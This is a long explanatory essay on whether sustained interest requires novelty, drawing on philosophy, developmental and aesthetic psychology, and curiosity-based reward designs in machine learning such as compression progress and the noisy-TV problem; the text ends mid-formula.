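# Does Interest Require Novelty, and Can Mathematics Supply It Without End?

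## The question and the argument behind it

Interest is the state in which something holds a mind's attention and draws it to find out more. In ordinary human life it goes together with novelty, and some writers extend this to every intelligent mind. They argue that a mind stays interested only while it keeps meeting something new, and that it cannot make the new for itself, so it has to keep exploring the world or get bored. The usual reply is that mathematics has no last number and no last theorem, so a patient mind could apparently occupy itself forever without exploring the world. The dispute turns up in debates about immortality, in speculation about how a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human) would spend its time, and in the design of artificial agents rewarded for curiosity.

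A short version of the argument comes from the transhumanist mailing lists of the 1990s, where people who hoped that technology would greatly lengthen their lives wondered what they would do with the extra time. One of them, Mitchell Porter, granted that there are infinitely many numbers and therefore infinitely many facts about them. But this "doesn't demonstrate that there's an infinity of *interesting* facts", he wrote. Perhaps there is only a finite amount of "qualitative novelty", after which everything repeats in kind, or perhaps the interesting facts never end but get ever harder to reach. In *Infinite boredom?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) quoted this message on 21 October and answered it without trying to count the interesting facts. He replied that facts are interesting for somebody in a certain situation, not in themselves. Peer review works partly because referees and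 readers happen to share tastes.

That reply improves Porter's question but doesn't settle it. We can still ask whether mathematics contains infinitely many facts that one particular mind, with its current tastes, would find interesting.

Fifteen years later, Luke Muehlhauser and Ben Goertzel had a similar dispute over pi in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), a written debate about what goals an artificial intelligence might have. Muehlhauser then ran the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the safety of artificial general intelligence, and Goertzel chaired the AI company Novamente. Bostrom had written that someone could build a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi. On 12 April 2012, Goertzel wrote that he doubted this would happen in practice. He argued that calculating decimals is a simple operation that doesn't need superintelligence,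 so a system with that goal would very likely end up pursuing something "less idiotic" once it had contact with the real world.

A reader objected in the comments that pi is "endlessly interesting". People with no built-in love of pi happily spend their lives hunting for sequences in its digits, proving that it is transcendental (not the root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients), inventing new algorithms, competing to write the shortest program that prints it and building supercomputers to calculate it. The reader concluded that anyone arguing that a superintelligence would surely get bored should pick a different example. Another commenter called this a straw man, since Goertzel had not mentioned boredom and the reader had made up the quoted line about it, and the two sides never agreed.

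The complaint is correct about the text, because Goertzel was predicting which goals a capable system would keep, and a system could keep a goal without being interested in anything. The objection also changes the activity. Bostrom's example was *calculating* the decimals of pi, and nearly everything on the reader's list is some other way of studying pi. A person might find the ten-billionth digit very dull and still care a great deal about whether all ten digits appear equally often. Even so, the list is a good example of the appeal to mathematics, because it shows how one short definition can provide a lifetime of things to do.

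### Interest, interestingness and two kinds of novelty

Bostrom's point is hard to state without distinguishing interest, which is a state of mind, from interestingness, which is a property of things. A passenger so absorbed in a crossword that she misses her stop is in a state of interest. Interestingness is the property that makes a thing, such as the crossword, deserve or produce interest, usually relative to a particular mind and what that mind already knows. A railway timetable, for example, can be very interesting to someone with a train to catch but not to the rest of the household. Deserving interest is also different from producing it, since a beautiful proof may deserve the interest of a student who is too tired to feel any.

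Novelty is also relative to a mind, because it is difference from what that mind has already met *or could already predict*. A reader who worked out the murderer in chapter three of a detective novel finds much less novelty in the last chapter than a reader who didn't, even though both are reading it for the first time.

The most important distinction in the dispute is between external and internal novelty. External novelty is new data from outside the mind, such as a letter with news of a cousin's wedding. Internal novelty is what a mind reaches by working on what it already has. In Sudoku, for example, the printed clues determine every empty square, so the solver needs no further information, yet she doesn't know the finished grid until she has worked it out. A good part of the disagreement depends on whether the finished grid counts as new or as something she had all along.

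### The outside-supply argument

The case for endless exploration can now go into steps. Call it the outside-supply argument:

1. A mind stays interested only as long as it keeps meeting novelty.
2. A mind cannot produce novelty for itself.
3. So a mind that stays interested without end must have a source of novelty outside itself.
4. The only such source is the world, and a mind draws on it by exploring.
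5. So a mind that stays interested without end must keep exploring the world.

Step 3 follows from 1 and 2, and step 5 from 3 and 4, so a critic has to reject a premise. Premise 2 is very strong, and the sudoku example already casts doubt on it. But the argument still works with a weaker premise, that a mind can produce some novelty for itself and eventually runs out. *The Novelty Incubation Hypothesis* (2025), a self-described speculative theory, depends on this weaker premise. It describes civilizations that have used up everything they can know or work out, and that then seed isolated universes, perhaps including ours, so that minds they have not influenced will come up with ideas they could not foresee. The hypothesis assumes that these civilizations have run out of novelty, and someone who believes mathematics is endless would reject that assumption.

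One way to resist the argument is to deny premise 1. If interest depends on how a mind is built, perhaps some minds could stay interested without any novelty. Bostrom even suggested that the human criterion of interest could be replaced with any other.

Another is to deny premise 2. Earlier in 1997, Porter (1997), in *Boredom*, had asked whether a mind with a final theory of physics, and final answers about consciousness and ethics, would be doomed to boredom unless it erased some of its own knowledge. He suggested that the final theory might be a starting point for limitless investigation, like the axioms of set theory, the short list of assumptions from which mathematicians can derive most of their subject. He also thought such a mind might have to invent new things to stay interested. The Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Boredom*, answered the next day with the Game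 of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Anyone can learn these rules in a minute, but Sandberg wrote that people who had known them for years were still "surprised and delighted" by patterns such as one that generates the prime numbers.

Sandberg's example refutes the strong version of premise 2, at least for minds like ours, because knowing the rules of a system does not mean knowing what the system will do. It is much less effective against the weak version, because a few decades of surprises don't show that the supply is endless. Also, most of the people who were delighted by the prime-generating pattern learned of it from someone else, so for them the novelty was external.

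One can also accept the conclusion and go exploring, but whether that works for ever depends on the universe. In February 1997, members of the same mailing list compared two physical futures. In the one associated with the physicist Freeman Dyson, the universe expands and cools, and life thinks more and more slowly. In Frank Tipler's, the universe collapses, and life fits an infinite amount of thinking into the time before the end. A message titled *Re: Platonic materialism, and Truth* (1997) pointed out that the collapse would produce new physical challenges infinitely many times, while Dyson's universe would eventually become "tame". Anyone who accepts all the premises should find this alarming, since a tame universe means an end to interest. The message was a reply to Eric Watt Forste (1997), in *Re: Platonic materialism, and Truth*, who was not alarmed. Forste thought that boredom depends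 on how well adapted one is to the latest changes in one's environment, and that someone whose goals centre on improving herself will easily find new challenges. This partly denies premise 2, because it lets the mind create its own challenges.

The appeal to mathematics belongs with Sandberg's reply. Its defenders accept premise 1, since the pi enthusiast stays interested *because* there is always something new to learn about pi, but they reject premise 2. To defeat the weak version as well as the strong one, they must show both that a mind can reach new mathematics without new data and that the interesting part of mathematics never runs out. Porter's doubt concerns only the second claim, as he had already conceded that the facts are endless.

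Mathematical platonists, who hold that numbers exist independently of anyone's thinking, may say that a mathematician at her desk is exploring something outside her mind. On their view, premise 4 is the faulty one, because the physical world is not the only thing outside the mind. This makes little difference to the question of boredom. Novelty counts as internal here if no new data has to come in, so a theorem that someone derives from axioms she already has is internal novelty, whether or not theorems exist outside the mind.

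### Three meanings of "necessary"

Premise 1 amounts to the claim that novelty is necessary for interest, and people who assert it can mean at least three different things.

They may mean that it is true by definition. On this view, if interest draws a mind to find out more, there must be more to find out. This is nearly right, but the definition guarantees only that the mind wants to know something, not that it will find anything new. A man searching the same drawer for his keys for the fourth time is strongly drawn to find out more, though the drawer has nothing new in it. A related argument builds interest into the meaning of intelligence. Bostrom had mentioned highly intelligent people who find nothing interesting because they are depressed. Mark Crosby (1997), in *Re: Infinite boredom?*, replied that such people are about as "EFFECTIVELY intelligent" as an idle supercomputer. Bostrom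 (1997), in his own *Re: Infinite boredom?*, answered that they might well keep working out of habit, or for fear of the consequences of neglect. If so, useful thinking can continue after interest has gone, and Crosby can keep the link between interest and intelligence only by stipulating it.

The claim may instead concern human psychology. Bostrom took this view, writing that it is a "contingent fact about human (and animal) psychology" that complexity and variety tend to interest us, and that evolution could have made us otherwise. On this reading, experiments can test the premise, and the answer might well be a matter of degree.

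The claim may instead cover every possible mind. The outside-supply argument needs this reading if its conclusion is to apply to any intelligence, and it is the hardest to establish. The best-known attempt uses decision theory's exploration/exploitation tradeoff. An agent that always takes the best option it has found so far may miss a better one, so it should sometimes try something else, and therefore any rational agent will sometimes get bored. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects the last step. He argues in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that boredom is the human way of exploring and that an ideal agent could explore without it. The objection looks sound as far as it goes, since a program could set aside one trial in twenty for untested options without ever being bored.

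A single pi enthusiast is enough to refute the claim that no mind could spend its life on pi. But these enthusiasts find new things in pi all the time, so they are not a counterexample to premise 1 on any of these readings. Because they are human, their example also does not show what an unfamiliar kind of mind would do.

### Formal systems and Kolmogorov complexity

Two technical ideas make premise 2 precise enough to argue about. The older is the formal system, which consists of symbols, rules that determine which strings of symbols are well formed, some starting strings (the axioms) and rules for deriving new strings from old ones. A proof is a finite list of strings in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a theorem is the last line of a proof. A machine can check a proof without understanding it. In one very small system, the only axiom is |+|=||, read as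 "one plus one is two". One rule adds a stroke just before the plus sign and another at the far right; the other adds a stroke just before the equals sign and another at the far right. The first rule turns the axiom into ||+|=|||, or "two plus one is three". The theorems of this system are exactly the true sums of two positive whole numbers. There are infinitely many of them, all different, but a page of them would be tedious to read, which is a simple case of Porter's worry. The systems mathematicians care about, such as the axioms of set theory, work in the same way with richer symbols and rules.

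The other idea is Kolmogorov complexity, after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

where $U$ is some fixed programming language or machine, $p$ is a program and $|p|$ is its length in bits. Switching to another general-purpose language changes $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$. No algorithm can compute $K$ for every string, but any program that prints a string puts a ceiling on it. Pi is a handy case. *Computing Pi in C* takes apart a program by Dik T. Winter that prints the first 800 digits and is only 160 bytes long. Packed as tightly as possible, 800 arbitrary digits take about 332 bytes. Very few strings can be shortened like this, for the simple reason that there are not enough short programs to go round: fewer than one in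 $10^{414}$ of all 800-digit strings has a program of 160 bytes or less. Nor does the program have to grow much as the output does. To print the first $n$ digits it needs a fixed recipe plus the number $n$, and writing down $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits.

By this measure, someone who has a program for computing pi gets almost nothing new from the digits, however many she prints. But until she runs it, she cannot say what the 801st digit is, and by the definition of novelty given above, that digit will be new to her when it appears.

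## How far human interest depends on novelty

Hardly anyone would care to learn the 801st digit of pi, even though it would be new to them, so novelty is not enough for interest. Premise 1 of the outside-supply argument is a different claim, that interest can't last without novelty. Humans are the obvious minds to test it on.

### Berlyne's curve and the infants

Much of the modern research goes back to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. In *Conflict, Arousal, and Curiosity* (1960) and later work, he argued that novelty, complexity, uncertainty and conflict attract attention. A complex pattern has many different parts. An uncertain event could turn out in several ways, and a thing causes conflict when it prompts incompatible responses, as a drawing of a lion with an elephant's head might. Each property raises arousal, the general alertness of brain and body. Berlyne thought that liking follows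 an inverted U, rising as a thing becomes more arousing and then falling as it becomes too much to take in.

Novelty is only one of the four, so Berlyne's account is looser than premise 1. A very complex tapestry might hold someone's attention long after it has stopped being new. *Revisiting Rossion and Pourtois with new ratings for automated complexity, familiarity, beauty* describes a well-known weakness of the account, which is that nobody can say in advance where the peak will be. If people prefer the simpler of two pictures, a defender of the curve can reply that the more complex one was past the peak. If they prefer the more complex one, the defender can reply that neither picture had reached the peak.

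To test the idea properly, researchers need a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on what people turn out to like. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, built one for seven- and eight-month-old infants. In their first experiment, 42 infants watched animations of a patterned box that opened and closed. The first opening always revealed a toy. After that, the toy appeared with a probability between 0 and 1 that was fixed within each animation but varied between animations. Each animation ran until the infant looked away for one second, and an eye-tracker recorded when that happened.

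A simple statistical model kept count of what the infant had seen and gave a probability $p$ to each possible next event. The researchers measured the complexity of an event as

$$-\log_2 p$$

bits. The model starts out treating the two outcomes as equally likely. After ten openings with the toy in place, it gives an eleventh appearance a probability of 11/12, or about 0.13 bits, and an empty box a probability of 1/12, or about 3.6 bits. This is very close to novelty as defined earlier.

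The infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising, and least likely at about 1.25 bits, or a probability of roughly 42%. In the first experiment the effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The fitted model estimated that infants were about 23% more likely to look away at an event two standard deviations from average complexity than at an average one. The second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes, gave much stronger results. When the model also tracked which toy tended to follow which, it estimated that infants were about four times as likely to look away at an event two standard deviations from the average as at an average one.

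This is fairly good evidence that human attention depends on novelty before anyone has taught us to value it. It is evidence of a tendency rather than a strict requirement, since infants often kept watching events they could easily have predicted. The other end of the curve shows that more novelty is not always better, perhaps because the infants could not learn anything from overly surprising events.

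The right amount also seems to change as a mind learns. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* (2022) reviews evidence that children and adults also favour material of medium complexity, and its main finding is that attention moves to more complex structures with experience. Several older studies cited in *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* (2026) found that the upper limit on the complexity infants prefer rises with age. If this continues through life, a fixed stock of material will gradually become too simple for the person who studies it. That would support premise 1, because she couldn't stay interested just by going back to whatever once suited her.

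### Interest needs a sense that one can cope

Looking time is a rough measure of interest, but adults can report what interests them. In *What Is Interesting?* (2005), the psychologist Paul Silvia proposed that interest depends on two appraisals, or quick judgements. The first is that something is new, complex or otherwise hard to take in. The second, which Silvia called coping potential, is that one can understand it. By this account, a physics lecture in an unknown language would be uninteresting because the listener can't understand it, and a safety announcement would be uninteresting to regular flyers because they already know it.

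In one experiment, Silvia had people read a difficult abstract poem and gave half of them a small hint about its meaning. The readers with the hint found the poem more interesting. The poem was equally unfamiliar to both groups, so the hint mainly changed how able readers felt to understand it. Silvia found the same pattern with random polygons and visual art. People's appraisals of novelty and of their ability to understand predicted interest but not enjoyment.

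That last result matters here because much of the evidence against premise 1 concerns enjoyment. A later test of Silvia's account showed people calming and disturbing paintings. Their ratings of interest were unrelated to their ratings of pleasantness, and they found the disturbing paintings highly interesting. They also looked longer at the paintings that interested them.

Silvia's account does not fully support premise 1, however. His first appraisal combines novelty with complexity, so something familiar could still be interesting if it remained complex enough. The psychologists Klaus Scherer and Johnny Fontaine studied what people mean by the word "interest" and found that it includes relevance to a person's goals. That fits the traveller with her railway timetable. Even so, she wants to learn something from it, and she puts it away once she has memorised the departure time.

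### Liking what is familiar

The best-known evidence that people don't need novelty comes from the social psychologist Robert Zajonc. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), he proposed that repeated exposure to a thing is enough to improve a person's attitude to it, even without a reward or other pleasant association. He opened with a news story about an Oregon State University student who came to class for two months inside a big black bag, with only his bare feet showing. According to the professor, the other students' attitude changed from hostility to curiosity and finally to friendship.

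Some of Zajonc's evidence came from word counts. He asked 100 students which word in each of 154 pairs of opposites had the more favourable meaning, and in 126 pairs the preferred word was also the more common one in print. This doesn't show that frequency causes liking, since people may write more about things they like. Zajonc dealt with that problem in experiments that controlled how often people saw things that meant nothing to them. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, participants saw nonsense words, ideographs and photographs of men's faces 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. In general, the more often they had seen an item, the more favourably they rated it.

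The effect also appears in music, though not always strongly. In *Listen, Learn, Like! Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Involved in the Mere Exposure Effect* (2012), 21 people preferred melodies they had heard 32 times to melodies they had never heard. No other comparison among melodies heard 0, 2, 8 and 32 times was statistically significant.

These results would be a serious problem for premise 1 if it were about liking. One explanation is that familiar things are easy to process and that ease feels good, though Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman note in *Fluency, prediction and motivation* that this theory faces empirical and conceptual challenges. But liking a face because it is easy to recognise doesn't by itself make someone want to find out more about it. In the story of the black bag, the class was curious about the student before it was friendly to him, which suggests that interest and liking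 can come at different times, though one news story can't establish this.

*The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* summarises a two-factor model, which holds that people first come to like a thing as they learn that it is harmless, then get bored with it after too much exposure. The article also describes experiments by the psychologist David Stang, who found that people learn about a thing over repeated exposures and that this learning is itself rewarding. They learn simple things faster, so simple things may also bore them sooner. On Stang's explanation, the early exposures are pleasant partly because the person still has more to learn.

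Researchers still disagree about when repetition makes people like something more and when it makes them like it less. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* (2026) suggests that differences in method explain part of the disagreement. People in mere-exposure studies usually see everything before they rate it, while people in studies of aesthetic fatigue rate each picture as they see it, and their ratings fall. Learning more about other people doesn't reliably make us like them less, either. An influential set of studies from 2007 found that it did, but Horsham, Haydock-Symonds and colleagues (2025) repeated this work with 801 American undergraduates in *Does learning more about others impact liking them?* and found only weak support for it.

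### What people find the second time

Museums and films offer more to discover than nonsense words do. In *Enjoy It Again* (2019), the psychologist Ed O'Brien reports seven studies, with 3,356 participants in total, that tested whether people enjoy repeating such experiences as much as they expect to. For the first study, researchers recruited visitors leaving a genetics exhibit at a Chicago museum, where people could watch chicks in an incubator and learn about cloning. Some visitors predicted how much they would enjoy going straight round again, while others went round again and rated it. Those who predicted expected the repeat to be duller, but those who went round again enjoyed it about as much as their first visit.

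In the other studies, enjoyment fell with repetition. In one, described in Everyday Psych's *Repeat*, students chose a film they hadn't seen and watched it at home. Those who watched it again the next night enjoyed it less than the first time, but more than other students had predicted. Another group played the same computer game five times and enjoyed each round less than the last, but the decline was smaller than they had expected.

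These mistakes affect what people choose. Chicago Booth's *Time May Be the Best Treatment for Jealousy* describes an experiment in which 92% of participants chose a short virtual tour of a new city over repeating the one they had just taken. Most of them gave up part of their pay to do so, 12% on average. In another experiment, 61 of 81 people chose to spend ten minutes on their phones instead of continuing a game, yet those who kept playing were happier afterwards.

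Novelty helps explain why the repeats in O'Brien's studies were better than expected, so his results are not the evidence against premise 1 that they seem to be. In his fourth and fifth studies, he compared two explanations: people might forget that familiarity is pleasant in itself, or they might forget how much they missed the first time. The second explanation did better. How much people underestimated the repeat depended on how complex the material was, and the amount of novelty they found on the repeat helped to account for the error, even when they had all had the same exposure. Someone who imagines seeing a film again replays the scenes she remembers, and she can't replay details she never noticed.

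These repeats contained novelty, so they do little to undermine premise 1. But unnoticed details explained the gap between prediction and experience, not necessarily all the enjoyment of a repeat. We also can't infer much about the thousandth repeat from two visits to a museum or five rounds of a game. O'Brien (2026), in *Bored?*, accepts that enjoyment usually declines with repetition, but argues that people can slow the decline by changing how they think about an activity.

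In one of the experiments he describes there, people who ate popcorn one piece at a time with chopsticks enjoyed it more than people who used their fingers, but only in the first of two trials. By the second trial, the chopsticks were no longer new. The popcorn was the same throughout, so in this case a new way of eating it briefly made up for the lack of novelty in the food.

Music is a harder case, because some listeners get shivers from the same passage of the same recording day after day, long after they have memorized it. They probably don't discover something each time, yet the passage holds their attention and the pleasure can be intense. But a listener who waits for a chord she knows is coming doesn't want to find anything out, so by the definition used here she is enjoying the music without being interested in it. One could object that this definition rules out the best counterexample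 to the premise. The objection has some force, since in ordinary speech a person can be "interested in" a song she knows by heart. Still, the difference between enjoyment and interest doesn't come from the definition alone, because Silvia also found it in experiments.

### Hume and the pleasure of hard problems

The appeal to mathematics suggests that difficulty could also substitute for novelty. David Hume gave the classic account of this idea in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), in the section "Of curiosity, or the love of truth". He asked why people enjoy discovering truths and argued that truth alone can't be the reason. The answer to a routine sum is as true and certain as the answer to a deep problem in algebra, but working out the sum gives little pleasure and may even be painful.

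Hume's first explanation is that we enjoy using our minds. "What is easy and obvious is never valu'd", he wrote, and even a difficult truth gives little pleasure if we reach it without effort. We like following a mathematician's proofs, but we would enjoy just being told the results much less, even by someone we trusted completely, because we would only have to listen.

He doubted that exercise was enough, and added that the truth must have some importance. He observed that one can multiply algebraic problems to infinity, yet few mathematicians enjoy doing so, and most turn to something more useful. Some 250 years later, Porter raised a similar doubt about whether endless facts would be endlessly interesting.

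The importance Hume had in mind doesn't require a person to care much about the benefit itself. He compared philosophy to hunting. A hunter who ignores a profit ten times greater elsewhere is delighted to bring home half a dozen woodcocks after several hours' work, but he gets no satisfaction from shooting crows. He can't take the chase seriously unless the birds are worth eating, but once he is in the middle of it, he cares about succeeding for its own sake.

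Some of O'Brien's recent evidence fits this second condition. He and a colleague had people play the same game repeatedly, with the winnings going either to the player or to a charity of their choice. Those who played for charity lost their enjoyment more slowly, though the game was identical. Players again reported enjoyment rather than interest, so the experiment shows at most that importance can keep a repeated activity pleasant.

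Difficulty clearly can't replace novelty if the difficulty is that of finding something out. A crossword is hard only while the solver doesn't know the answers. If she returns to it and remembers them all, the difficulty has gone along with the novelty. Hume's own example works the same way. A student may know that a theorem is true and still enjoy the proof, but the reasons are new to her. If she knew every step and could see at once how they fit together, she would have nothing left to work out.

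Performing is different. A pianist may know every note of a study and still find it hard enough to take all her attention. Often she is still finding things out, such as which fingering stops her left hand from dragging. But suppose she has settled all of that and only has to concentrate to avoid mistakes. Difficulty is then holding her attention with almost no novelty, so she is a good example of absorption but a poor one of interest. Anyone who counts absorption as interest should therefore reject premise 1 for humans.

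The first kind of difficulty is more relevant to mathematics, and it depends on novelty but doesn't require new data. The student in Hume's example could have shut the book after reading the axioms and the theorem and looked for the proof herself. What she found would have been new to her and would have taken more effort, which on Hume's account makes it more enjoyable.

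## Why novelty must also be learnable

A television tuned to no station shows a new picture many times a second, and nobody could predict any of them. By the definition used here, static is about as novel as anything can be, yet people soon stop watching it. The infants who looked away from very surprising events may have been doing much the same thing. Static doesn't refute premise 1 of the outside-supply argument, which says only that interest needs novelty. But it shows that the premise asks for too little, because a mind could meet new static for ever and be bored throughout. A repaired version is:

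1′. A mind stays interested only as long as it keeps encountering *learnable* novelty, meaning novelty with a pattern the mind can learn.

Premise 2 must also change, to say that a mind cannot produce learnable novelty for itself. This helps defenders of the argument, because a critic can no longer cite a computer with a built-in source of random digits as a counterexample. The computer never runs out of unpredictable digits, but they contain no pattern to learn. However, defenders must now also accept that exploring the world keeps a mind interested only if the world keeps supplying patterns that the mind can learn.

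"Learnable" is still vague. Researchers who build curious machines have had to define it more exactly, because their programs learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. They have tried several ways to calculate that reward.

### Rarity, surprise and the noisy television

The simplest method rewards a program for meeting whatever it has met least often. If $N(x)$ is the number of times it has met $x$, a common choice is

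$$r(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x)}}$$

so the tenth meeting earns about a third as much as the first. The computer scientists Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Position*, point out that in a small world such a program ends up meeting everything equally often and then stops learning. In a large world it may never meet exactly the same thing twice, so the reward depends on which things the designer treats as the same. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a related trap, a screen that steps through an endless series of new images and could hold a novelty-seeking agent for ever.

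Another method rewards the program for being surprised. The program predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its mistake:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat{x}_{t+1} - x_{t+1} \rVert$$

Here $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ is the prediction and $x_{t+1}$ is what the program observes. One can also measure surprise in bits, as $-\log_2 p$, as Kidd and colleagues did for infants. Jürgen Schmidhuber built a system of this kind in 1990. As he explains in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), it relied on the optimistic assumption that a program will improve wherever its errors are large.

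Static breaks that assumption because the program can't learn to predict it, so its errors stay large and it keeps getting rewarded. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, note that even a program with a perfect model of its world would seek out the most random events, because its average reward for an event equals the event's average surprise. They put a noisy television in a simulated maze and found that it drastically slowed their agents' learning, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training.

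One proposed solution was to reward surprise only about things the agent can influence. An agent can't normally influence static, so it should ignore the screen. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker et al., 2021) describes how this fails once the agent has a remote control, because it can then change the picture.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) says that in a noisy world, an agent that seeks surprise does no better than one that moves at random, because it gets stuck at the noisiest events.

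Burda and colleagues warn that even a perfectly regular source can have the same result if a poor learning algorithm makes it unpredictable. For example, a screen showing the digits of pi would trap a program that couldn't learn the rule that produces them.

### Rewards for learning something

A better reward would stop once there was nothing left to learn. Information gain does this by measuring how much an observation changes a learner's beliefs. If the learner gives each hypothesis $\theta$ a probability $P(\theta)$ before it observes $x$ and $P(\theta \mid x)$ afterwards, the gain is

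$$\sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(\theta \mid x)}{P(\theta)}$$

bits. Suppose that a learner thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. If it sees tails, it knows the coin is fair and has gained one bit. Later tosses are just as unpredictable as before, but the learner gains nothing from them, so a fair coin can't hold its attention as it would hold the attention of a program that seeks surprise.

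A telephone directory shows the flaw in this measure. A learner that considers every seven-digit number equally likely gains about 23 bits of information from each entry, up to the last page. But the numbers contain no pattern, so the learner is only memorising them, and knowing one doesn't help it predict the next.

Learning progress measures improvement instead of changes of belief. If $e_t(x)$ is the learner's error on $x$ at time $t$, the reward is how much the error falls after the learner trains on $x$:

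$$r_t = e_t(x) - e_{t+1}(x)$$

Static should bring little reward in the long run, since the learner never gets much better at predicting it. But Bhaskara and Wang note that measuring progress after every step gives a very rough estimate. They trained a second program to estimate how much of the prediction error could never be removed, and rewarded only the rest. In a small grid world with both learnable and random events, agents with this reward learned a more accurate model than agents that sought surprise or rarity.

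They also point out that a reward for progress on the latest observation alone doesn't account for what the learner forgets. A robot with a very small memory could learn the layout of one room, forget it while learning the layout of another, and then go back. It could walk between the two rooms forever and collect a reward for progress on every visit, though it would never know more than one room at a time.

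### Compression progress and a thousand digits of pi

Schmidhuber's solution to these problems is to reward compression progress, the number of bits by which a learner shortens its description of its data. The learner stores its whole history $h$ and keeps looking for shorter programs that reproduce it. If $C(p,h)$ is the number of bits it takes to describe $h$ with program $p$, including the program itself, the reward for finding a better program is

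$$r = C(p_{\text{old}},h) - C(p_{\text{new}},h)$$

The learner tests both programs on the same history, so the forgetful robot would lose as many bits in one room as it gained in the other. Memorising the directory brings no gain either, because moving a telephone number from the data into the program leaves the total length unchanged.

Suppose that a learner receives a thousand sevens, a thousand random digits and the first thousand digits of pi. Each sequence takes about 3,322 bits to store uncompressed, since a decimal digit carries $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. The learner already knows how to shorten repetition, and a C program that prints a thousand sevens takes about 300 bits. Later it finds a program for pi. Dik Winter's program takes 160 bytes, or 1,280 bits, and changing two of its numbers makes it print a thousand digits instead of 800.

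| Sequence | Bits before the discovery | Bits after it | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand sevens | about 300 | about 300 | 0 |
| A thousand random digits | 3,322 | 3,322 | 0 |
| A thousand digits of pi | 3,322 | 1,280 | 2,042 |

Before the discovery, the learner could not tell pi from the random digits, and counting how often each digit appears would not have helped. Schmidhuber stated as fact in 2008 that every finite sequence of digits occurs in pi as often as it would in a random sequence, although nobody had proved this at the time. If he was right, a simple statistical learner can only guess the digits, and has to search for a program to do better.

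The learner makes all its progress at once, when it finds the program. If it had stored ten thousand digits first, the discovery would have saved about 31,900 bits. Digits that arrive after the discovery add no savings, because the learner can already print them. By this measure, the digits are interesting only while the learner is finding the program.

But the learner can predict the digits of pi without knowing whether all ten appear equally often in the long run, or why pi is transcendental. A proof of either would not make its program any shorter, so it would earn no reward if the history contained only digits. To earn one, the learner would need a history that also contained statements about pi, or a measure that gave credit for saving work. Schmidhuber mentions such a measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. With base-two logarithms, computing the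 same digits a million times faster with a program of the same length would earn only about 20 bits, which seems a small reward for a new algorithm.

### Schmidhuber's theory of interest

Schmidhuber thinks the same principle explains much of human curiosity, art, humour and science. He identifies the beauty of data $D$ for an observer with how compactly that observer can describe it. Interestingness is then the rate at which beauty increases:

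$$I(D,O(t)) \sim \frac{\partial B(D,O(t))}{\partial t}$$

where $O(t)$ is the observer's state at time $t$ and $B$ is beauty. A dark room is very easy to describe and static is impossible to shorten, so neither allows any progress and both are boring. A song that someone has just heard ten times in a row is too predictable, and one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm may be too irregular. The best choice is a song with a pattern she is about to recognise. Schmidhuber includes pure mathematicians among the people whom this drive motivates, and he describes Newton's law of gravity as a short program that compresses many observations of falling apples.

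This theory improves on Berlyne's curve because it explains why the peak moves. As people learn, simpler patterns stop yielding progress and harder ones become learnable. The theory also fits Silvia's experiment with the abstract poem, in which a small hint made the poem more interesting without making it more familiar. However, a defender of the theory could explain almost any preference by supposing that the person was making unconscious progress.

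Schmidhuber proposed a test in which people would learn to predict sequences and report how rewarding it felt. He expected the reward to be greatest when their predictions were improving fastest. In 2008 he cited an experiment in which a measure of changing beliefs predicted some shifts of visual attention, but much of his other evidence was anecdotal, such as the grin he saw in the mirror while learning to juggle.

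### Looks's two objections

Moshe Looks, a researcher at Google, accepted much of this theory but doubted that it fully describes human interest. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010), he repeats a thought experiment by Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a random starting number, the seed, into a much longer sequence that looks random. Suppose a learner stores a sequence of $2n$ bits generated from a seed of $n$ bits, and then reads the seed. It can now replace the sequence with the seed and the generator, which saves about $n$ bits. With a million-bit seed, this saving is nearly 500 times the progress in the pi example, but most people would find it very uninteresting.

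Looks notes that the result depends on whether running time counts. If only length counts, the learner could store the beginning of the sequence and a program that tries every possible seed until the output matches it, so reading the seed would save nothing. But a seed of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values, too many for any real learner to try when $n$ is large. Looks also considers measuring a description by its length plus the logarithm of its running time, and estimates that the seed would then save only about $\log n$ bits. This estimate seems too low, because the search needs about $n$ bits of the sequence to identify the right seed, and its running time adds about another $n$. The total is therefore about $2n$ bits without the seed and about $n$ with it, so the dull discovery still earns a very large reward.

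Looks suggests giving more weight to progress on some data than on others. Faces and books would count, for example, while the output of a random-number generator would not. This solves the problem, but compression alone no longer explains interest, because something else has to supply the weights. Hume had made a similar point about algebra problems when he required importance as well as difficulty.

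Looks's other objection is about timing. A consistent agent values a reward $r$ that is $t$ days away at $r\gamma^t$, for some constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. People behave more as if its value were

$$\frac{r}{1+t}$$

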